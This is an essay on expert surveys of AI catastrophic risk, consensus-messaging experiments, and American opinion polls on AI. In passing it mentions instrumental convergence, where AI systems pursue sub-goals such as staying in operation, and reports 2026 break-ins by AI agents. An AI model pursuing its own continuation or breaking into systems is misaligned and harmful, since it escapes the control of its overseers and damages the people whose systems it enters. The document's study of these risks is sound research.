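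### Who counts as an expert

A survey can avoid this problem, but someone must first decide whom to ask. Machine learning researchers are the obvious choice because they know how the systems work, but many of them don't know the arguments about catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem. The safety researchers in the sample knew these ideas well but were somewhat weaker on machine learning itself.

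The least concerned people were also the least familiar with the safety concepts, which Field takes as a reason to teach the concepts better. That may be right, but the causation could also go the other way, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Not knowing the vocabulary doesn't necessarily make them worse judges of whether the danger is real. The comparison also depends on only about ten safety researchers, 9% of the sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme.

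Academic habits also affect what experts say about AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic researcher, recalls that futurists used to argue from abstract frameworks while academics avoided such speculation, because earlier generations had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. Academics are still somewhat more cautious, but it is now hard to find a concrete task that they are sure AI won't soon be able to do. Some even say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they haven't changed how they live.

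Staff at frontier developers see the newest systems first, but they have money and careers at stake, and they publish less than they used to. Other surveys define expertise very broadly. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three professors of mathematics gave the highest estimates, 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

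The third group has a point. No profession has a record of correctly predicting whether a new technology will end civilisation, so nobody is an expert on that question the way a structural engineer is an expert on bridges. AI researchers know more from their work about some narrower questions, such as whether a given test would reveal that a model can break into a bank's computers.

### What the surveys found

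The best evidence about the wider research community comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues, and 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. In one version of a question about extreme risk, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

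The two figures look contradictory but describe the same answers. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35, 80

The median of the ten researchers' answers is 5%, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%, and the three most worried researchers account for 135 of that total. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 11% and the median would stay the same. If only the four researchers who answered 10% or more signed a statement, the signers' mean would be 36%, even though none of the ten had changed their minds.

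Many AI researchers think the chance of extinction is tiny, and a minority think it is very large, so it is misleading to say that "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction", or a 16% chance. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

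Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* has its main complaint in its title. A survey could exaggerate risks by attracting worried people. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitations did not reveal the topic, that the group paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any questions reached the last page. Even if everyone who dropped out was among the least concerned, the median would still be 5%. This calculation deals well with people who started the survey and stopped, but it doesn't cover the 85% who never started. Grace and her team compared the available demographic details of people who answered and people who didn't, but those details don't directly show how worried the people who didn't answer were.

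AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until late summer 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The group invited 19,874 people, 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The question whose median answer was 5% in 2023 now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

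The doubling of the median in a year may reflect a smaller change in opinion than it suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small number of people in the middle change their answers. If the two fives in the example above became tens, the median would double while the mean rose by one point, compared with the actual rise in the mean of about two points.

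Wording can have a much larger effect than that. The same researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about machines being able to automate every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The two milestones differ a little, but not enough to explain a 56-year gap. The extinction figures are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

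Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a larger survey, in which University College London polled 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern, according to Portfolio. Grace, who has an interest in defending a rival survey, points out that this one had a response rate of 4%. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person can put extinction at 10% and worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts' own respondents did roughly this in the 2024 round, when 83% saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

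All of these answers predate the incidents of 2026. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. That share is no higher than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024, but it gives no sign of a sudden consensus.

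### Why the 2026 risk ranking looks more alarming

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave estimates, saw how the others answered, and could then revise their own. The experts think that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

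The definition of catastrophe explains much of the difference. An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still put the chance of extinction near zero.

The panel also differed from AI Impacts' sample. It included risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. Each member rated the severity and likelihood only of risks in which they had expertise. It is sensible to have people who know about cyberattacks estimate the risk of cyberattacks, but people also tend to specialise in problems they already consider serious.

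Even this panel of 272 experts did not share a main worry. When its members chose the three areas that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

### Agreement on the odds, on priority and on precautions

Researchers can disagree about the probability of catastrophe and still agree that the risk deserves priority, or agree on what a careful company should do. People buy fire insurance without knowing the exact odds of a fire. Agreement on precautions would matter most for a norm against reckless deployment, because a company can check its conduct against a precaution but not against a probability.

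Two surveys asked directly about precautions. In 2023 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wrote to 92 people it considered leading experts, from AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, and 51 answered. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks. They chose people for their knowledge of particular fields, including AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination. The table compares the answers with those from the broader surveys. The AI Impacts figures are those reported in Portfolio.

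| Object of agreement | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% give extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance |
| Priority | AI Impacts, 2024 | 72% want more or much more safety research |
| Priority | Field, 2025 | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Precautions | GovAI, 2023 | 98% think labs should assess risks before deployment |
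| Precautions | Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Over 60% back risk assessments and outside audits before deployment, in every risk area |
| Pace of development | AI Impacts, 2024 | 34% prefer faster, 29% the current pace, 34% slower |

Agreement looks strongest on precautions, but the comparison isn't fair because GovAI selected its experts by reputation, many of them from organisations that work on making AI safe. Such people were unlikely to oppose risk assessments. With 51 answers, 98% means about fifty people. Who is surveyed makes a big difference even on a mild statement. When asked whether technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, Field's safety researchers averaged 4.71 on a five-point scale of agreement, while people in industry averaged 3.71.

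The answers on priority also show weaker support than they first appear to. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They seem to think that researchers should give some thought to catastrophic risks but that people exaggerate them. That is a reasonable position, but people who hold it might well refuse to sign a statement that puts AI in the same class as nuclear war.

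Only AI Impacts asked one large sample all three kinds of question, if a preferred pace of development counts as a view about precautions. Its respondents agreed on priority but split into thirds on the pace of development. Opinion may have changed since. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, though the two samples are too different to compare closely.

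The most likely explanation for the pattern is that experts agree most on the precautions that restrain a developer least. Assessing a model before release takes some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, and the company may still release the model afterward. A company that slows down loses its lead. The agreement is enough to support a rule that nobody should deploy an untested model, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do when the test results are bad and a competitor is about to launch.

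Even so, the less demanding rule could attract people whom the statements on extinction put off. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development, and they want governments to regulate AI wherever its use has serious consequences. They could support a norm against careless deployment while opposing a ban on superintelligence. They might be harder to persuade that the norm should cover internal deployment, because it doesn't involve a setting where the consequences are clearly serious, such as a hospital or court.

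The Delphi panel also agreed to some extent on who should act. Its members assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and saw users and the public as the most vulnerable. MIT's team infers from this, and from the disadvantage a developer faces if it slows down alone, that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

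### What a consensus process would add

A survey collects the opinions that people already have, often after a few minutes' thought, whereas a consensus process makes them argue before they settle on a conclusion. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says that a scientific consensus must rest on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Researchers must produce the evidence, someone must synthesize it, and experts must then work out what they can jointly conclude. He thinks the AI field has produced plenty of evidence and done a little to synthesize it, but has done nothing to form a consensus.

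His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees for their knowledge and to balance regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can set out rival interpretations and record dissent. Outside reviewers go through several drafts. Readers therefore learn how far the experts agree, which they can't learn from a list of signatures or a median.

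The International AI Safety Report looks like the nearest equivalent for AI. Bengio led the 2025 edition, which 96 experts wrote and 30 countries backed. Bommasani considers it the best synthesis of the evidence, but its purpose is to summarise research and point out existing agreement. The 2026 edition is also a synthesis. If the report describes a danger as well documented, that is information about the evidence, and it doesn't show that most AI researchers have weighed that evidence and agree on what companies should do.

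*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further in one respect, because its contributors set out to record what AI researchers around the world agree on. But their subject is which safety problems need research. They say that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to get companies to adopt good practice. Researchers who agree that science needs a reliable test for deception in AI models can still disagree about whether a company may release a model before the test exists.

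Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to take on the missing task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so a process there could more credibly claim to include the field than an invited panel could. He thinks the international AI summits are too political. He expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and answers that they don't need to agree on everything. He admits that the conference depends heavily on AI industry money, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. That may be optimistic when the subject is what those same companies must do before they deploy a product.

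Speed is a harder problem to solve. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, and even AI Impacts' survey data were more than 18 months old when published. A verdict on AI risk that took five years would concern models that companies had replaced long before. A process limited to one practical question, such as which tests a developer should run before using a new model internally, could finish much sooner, and it would not require Hinton and LeCun to agree about extinction risk.

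## Whether hearing that experts agree changes people's minds

Even if AI researchers agreed on which tests a developer should run before using a new model internally, most of the voters and customers who might pressure developers wouldn't know unless someone told them. The usual method is consensus messaging, which means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim in order to change their beliefs. Psychologists have tested it for more than a decade, mostly with the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Climate change is an easier case than AI because the scientists are nearly unanimous and much of the public doesn't know it.

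### How the gateway belief model works

The theory behind most of these experiments is the gateway belief model, in which a person's estimate of expert agreement opens the way to other changes of mind. As Logemann, Rode and colleagues explain in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), the changes should follow one another like this:

1. A person hears that nearly all the relevant scientists agree.
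2. If the person had guessed too low, the guess rises.
3. The person's own beliefs move towards the scientists' view, and the person worries more.
4. The stronger beliefs and the worry increase the person's support for public action.

Hearing that experts agree can change people's minds even if they haven't studied the evidence, because they can rely on the rule of thumb that experts who all agree are probably right.

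Under the model, the effect should shrink at each step. Suppose a message raises people's estimates of expert agreement by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around the average). If a change of one standard deviation in that estimate moves belief by 0.2 standard deviations, and the same change in belief moves support for action by 0.2, then support rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.02 standard deviations. The 0.2 is the top of the range that Logemann and colleagues found when they pooled three studies, which ran from 0.06 to 0.20. The estimate can affect support by several routes at once, so the total may be somewhat larger, but it will still be small.

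The later steps are also harder to prove. An experimenter can decide at random who hears the message, but not whose estimate rises in response. The people who revise their estimates most may be easier to persuade in general, which would also explain why their other beliefs change. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* shows how such correlations can mislead. In its first study, people who thought that scientists agreed about vaccines worried less about safety and supported vaccination policies more. The second study gave a randomly chosen group a message about the consensus and found no causal effect on support.

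### The climate experiment in 27 countries

The broadest test is by Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people online and first asked them what share of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average guess was 85%, about 12 points too low, and ranged from 76% in the Chinese sample to almost 90% in the German one. Some participants then read a message saying that 97% of climate scientists agree, and a control group read an unrelated message. The table gives the differences between the two groups afterwards.

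| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Share of the control group below the average person who read the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If the message had no effect, d would be 0, and the average person who read it would score higher than half of the control group. If the answers follow a bell curve, that share rises to about 68% when d is 0.47 and about 54% when d is 0.10. An effect of 0.10 is too small to notice by talking to the two groups.

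Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. The gateway model predicts a very small effect on support, so their result doesn't refute it. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take 40,000 people per group, and this experiment had about 3,500. The researchers also didn't ask about people's own beliefs beforehand, so they couldn't trace the model's whole chain of effects. But even if the model is right, the effect on support is so small that an experiment with thousands of people can barely detect it. Supporters of the AI statements who hope that voters will demand action against reckless companies need a message with a larger effect.

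Earlier research found much the same pattern. A 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on contested scientific topics, by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, found that consensus messages raised both perceived agreement and factual belief, though the effects were small. For climate change, Većkalov and colleagues cite earlier pooled effects of 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on beliefs and worry. In *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) still found an effect in an American sample after 26 days.

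How someone presents the figure also matters. In an experiment in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, the message's effect on people's later estimates of agreement was about seven points larger when they had to guess the level before learning the true one. A campaigner could easily copy this method, but it helps only with changing those estimates, which is the step that already works best.

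People who start with a low estimate of expert agreement have the most to learn from the message. Logemann and colleagues describe two German studies in which it improved people's estimates, though only slightly in one of them, and didn't significantly change their other attitudes. Germans already knew most of what the message told them. The same may be true of many participants in the 27-country sample, because the researchers recruited through social media and two thirds of the participants had a university degree. That sample may therefore understate the effect.

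### Genetically modified food, vaccines and the Czech doctors

Climate results don't always carry over to other subjects. Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2024), in *When experts matter*, tested several versions of a consensus message on 5,087 people in Spain. For genetically modified food, the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement and their belief that the food is safe, and it reduced support for a ban. For vaccines, none of the versions changed people's beliefs. Misconceptions about genetically modified food were especially common in the sample, so there were probably more errors for the message to correct.

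The result on the ban is one of the few in which a consensus message changed a policy preference. But that message made people more willing to permit a technology, while the statements on AI are meant to make them less willing, and it isn't clear that consensus messages work equally well for that purpose. People who learn that experts consider a food safe can stop worrying about it, but learning that experts consider AI dangerous gives them a new worry and perhaps a reason to avoid the subject.

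An older American study, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015), had a more positive result. Telling people that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe increased support for vaccines. But the study had only 206 participants, divided among four groups, so the Spanish experiment deserves more weight. People in Spain in the 2020s and the United States in 2015 may also have differed in how firmly they had made up their minds.

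The most encouraging result comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) measured what people did as well as what they thought. The researchers surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors early in 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that half of doctors did. The researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers, then repeatedly asked the whole sample over nine months whether they had received a dose.

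Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust to be five points higher than the control group did. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, their vaccination rate was about four points higher, and the gap was still there at the end of November. That is a large effect for a few charts, because between 70% and 75% of the control group had had a dose by then, which means the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly an eighth or more. Bartoš and colleagues also checked the self-reports against a separate survey and official vaccination certificates, and found very few false claims.

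People probably changed their behaviour in this case for several reasons. The public's estimates were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 12 in the climate experiment, and the gains came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' support for the vaccine. The charts also reported what doctors intended to do themselves, and a doctor who takes a vaccine puts their own health at stake. The most important reason is probably that people who changed their minds could act on their own. The vaccine was free, they already had to decide whether to take it, and a dose protected them whatever their neighbours did.

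People who come to fear reckless AI deployment have no such option. They can vote, sign a petition or cancel a subscription, but none of these protects them unless many others do the same. An engineer deciding whether to join a careless company is more like the Czech patient, because the decision is personal and the views of respected colleagues bear on it directly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a consensus message changes where engineers work.

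### What people conclude about the experts

People who hear that 97% of scientists agree may also infer something about the scientists, either that they are very good at finding the truth or that they share a bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, studied these inferences in a representative American sample. They asked participants to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and to say how strongly they would believe it at each level. Participants also rated the scientists' skill (their ability to detect the truth) and bias (their tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence).

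Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, so going from 50% to 97% agreement would raise it by about 11 points. Higher agreement also raised ratings of both the scientists' skill and their bias. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in how people saw the scientists, mainly their skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the total effect on belief. In one of their other samples, this share was only 9%.

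Giving people a reason to respect the scientists could also increase belief. A paragraph about the long history of climate science raised belief in climate change by about two points, on top of the effect of the agreement itself. Scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe would find it hard to write an equally reassuring paragraph, because they have no long record of tested predictions about such events. The news report *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* suggests that they also start with less public trust.

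These findings complicate the choice of signatories. When the head of OpenAI signs a sentence about extinction, some readers may credit his inside knowledge and others may suspect self-interest. A professor invites less suspicion but probably knows less about the newest systems. If the inferences about climate scientists also apply to AI experts, a list that includes both executives and professors should persuade more readers than either group alone, but this is a guess.

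A list of signatures can change people's estimates of expert agreement, even when it shouldn't. Logemann and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with a discredited petition in which 31,487 American scientists supposedly denied that people are changing the climate. Almost exactly the same number of people signed the pause letter. In the larger experiment, with 755 participants, people who saw the petition thought 63% of climate scientists agreed on human-caused climate change, compared with 72% in the control group. Their support for action also fell by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

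That fall in support is about 0.12 standard deviations, several times larger than the rise that the true message produced in the 27 countries. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ, but it suggests that creating doubt about a consensus may be at least as easy as publicising one. An expert statement on AI could likewise make readers overestimate how many researchers share the signers' fears, and a company that disliked the statement could try to create doubt about it by collecting a few thousand signatures of its own.

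Even an accurate message might do little good if the agreement it reports is only partial. Logemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which support for environmental policies fell when people heard that scientific agreement was around 80% rather than 98%. In the 27-country experiment, a third group read the 97% message and were also told that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Adding the 88% figure had no further effect. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people's guesses were already close to 88%, and that 12% dissent may have been enough to weaken the message.

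For AI, the corresponding numbers are much lower. Only about half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, so a listener could reasonably conclude that experts are split. A campaigner who wants a figure above 90% has to use a milder claim, such as the support for risk assessments in GovAI's small, hand-picked panel. But most of the public may already assume that experts favour testing dangerous products. Predicting the effect of such a message requires knowing how much agreement people assume before they hear it.

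### Whether consensus messages provoke resistance

Many people dislike being told what to think, and critics of consensus messaging worry that it hardens the opinions it is meant to change. In their review, Landrum and Slater call the influence of these messages on public opinion "hotly debated". Orchinik and colleagues' data partly support the critics. For about a quarter of the participants, belief fell on average as the imagined scientific agreement rose. When that agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief, perhaps because near-perfect agreement looked like a conspiracy. Orchinik and colleagues also mention a study of more than 60 countries in which the messages worked on liberals but not on other groups.

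These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The participants answered the same question five times on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers to such questions vary slightly even when their opinions don't change. If somebody says 82 and then 80, the analysis counts it as a drop. The levels of agreement were also hypothetical, and someone comparing 97% with 99% may think about the difference in a way that newspaper readers don't.

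Researchers have mostly failed to find groups that real messages push in the wrong direction. In the 27 countries Većkalov and colleagues studied, people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists revised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, but they had started lower and so had more room to move. A right-leaning person would probably still revise less than a left-leaning person who started from the same estimate, so the result doesn't show that political views make no difference. In Spain, Lyons and colleagues found that a conspiratorial view of the world made people more suspicious of genetically modified food but didn't weaken the effect of the message. Logemann and colleagues report that the meta-analyses, including van Stekelenburg's, found no evidence that messages backfire.

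Both sides can be partly right, because a message can annoy people without reversing their beliefs, and a minority can react badly without this showing in the average. A hostile minority matters little to a campaign aimed at voters if the majority moves toward the experts' view. It matters more for a norm among a dozen companies, where one executive who takes a statement as an attack may also be the one who refuses to hold back on deployment.

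### What researchers have tested on AI

Two experiments, both registered in advance, have applied the gateway model to AI, and both used messages that promoted the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports that consensus messages indirectly increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and these in turn were associated with more support. Hope mattered more for people who thought that scientists work together effectively, and beliefs mattered more for those who didn't.

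The experiments suggest that at least the early steps of the model apply to AI, but they don't show that a warning would work. A warning has to create worry, and worry changed by only 0.05 in the 27-country experiment. An indirect effect may also reflect that some people are easier to persuade than others. And if the public hears that experts agree on both AI's benefits and its dangers, the messages may partly cancel out, even though they are compatible.

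*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings about AI, but not the effect of expert agreement. It compared messages about different AI risks among 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. If so, extinction is the hardest risk for expert statements to persuade people about, though expert agreement might make up for some of that difficulty.

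*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the survey from the Harvard event in March 2026, where the attempt at persuasion was much longer. The evening was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, already about 50%, rose by six points to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change them.

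Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but their responses fit poorly with the view that anyone who understands the arguments becomes more worried.

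There are good reasons to discount the result. The audience was self-selected, and there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also tell him what he wants to hear, even anonymously. The speaker, Nate Soares, had co-written the book, and he wrote the survey with Greg Kestin, who moderated the conversation. They acknowledge most of these limits. The event also tested the effect of hearing arguments, not of hearing that experts agree, and an hour of arguments is far more than most people will ever hear about an expert statement.

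No published randomised experiment seems to have tested the AI-risk statements themselves or varied what people learn about the signatories. Researchers could easily run one. They could show one group the extinction sentence alone, a second the sentence with its academic signatories, a third the sentence with the company heads who signed it, a fourth the results of a representative survey of AI researchers, and a control group something unrelated. Detecting an effect of 0.10, about the size of the largest effect on belief in the climate experiment, would require around 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in all. Researchers could also test whether the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war puts people off, a possibility that Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raises but can't settle with its data.

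The people who matter most to a norm among developers are probably the hardest to influence this way. In the climate experiment, people who already knew the message changed their views least, and the Harvard audience showed a similar pattern with arguments about AI. Executives and engineers at frontier developers have heard the case for catastrophic risk many times, so another statement is unlikely to change what they think of it. It may still change what they think their colleagues believe, which is what a norm depends on, but none of these experiments measured that.

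## What opinion surveys show about the public and AI risk

Expert statements can pressure developers through the public, who vote, buy AI products and apply for jobs. Most Americans already share some of the signers' worry. It is less clear what they want companies to do about it, because their answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

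Four national polls from September and October 2026 measured public opinion after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. News organisations that do not campaign on AI sponsored the other three polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an Ipsos poll for Reuters, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

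| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
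| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, adults nationwide | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The negative majority doesn't seem to be peculiar to one pollster. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive answers in every one. He used only probability samples, for which pollsters pick people at random from telephone numbers or postal addresses. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

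Americans may be unusually worried about AI. Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Nearly all the good polling on catastrophic risk is American, so we can infer little from it about the pressure that developers in China or Europe might face at home.

### Whether opinion has changed

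Pollsters can only show a trend by repeating a question, and few have done so. The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which tracks how many people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The latest round had 3,488 participants. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, most recently with 3,270 adults. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports how responses to Quinnipiac's question about harm changed between April 2025, when Quinnipiac first asked it, and March 2026.

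| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

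Pew's figure jumped in 2023 and has barely moved since. ChatGPT was spreading fast that year, and the first two expert statements were in the news, so we can't tell from the series which of them, if either, changed people's minds. The first round, in 2021, is also a slightly unreliable baseline because, as Roser notes, Pew asked then about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, which it later dropped.

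Much of the recent increase in concern about AI has been among young adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase in any age group. Pew Research Center (2026) found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

Polls show surprisingly little effect from the incidents of July to September 2026. Pew and Gallup did their latest fieldwork before the incidents. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share expecting more harm than good was two points lower in September. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points to its highest level since March, but that rise is within the poll's margin of error. However, these questions are about AI's effects in general, so fear of runaway AI agents could have grown without changing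 the answers.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

How concerned people are about extinction is a poor guide to how likely they think it is. A person may be very concerned about a 2% chance of losing everyone they love. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out in its first poll on the subject, from April 2023, that people can answer a question about concern based on how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

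In October 2026, 33% of Americans told Ipsos they saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, less than half the share who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. This was the lowest figure for any danger on Ipsos's list. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of rising inequality.

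Results also change when surveys ask for a number. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. The average and median were both higher than those of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed that year, but this doesn't establish that the public is more pessimistic than the experts. When Rethink Priorities offered verbal answers instead of percentages two months earlier, an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". The earlier poll asked about shorter periods, which explains some of the difference. Many people also probably have no settled estimate and pick whatever seems reasonable on the scale in front of them.

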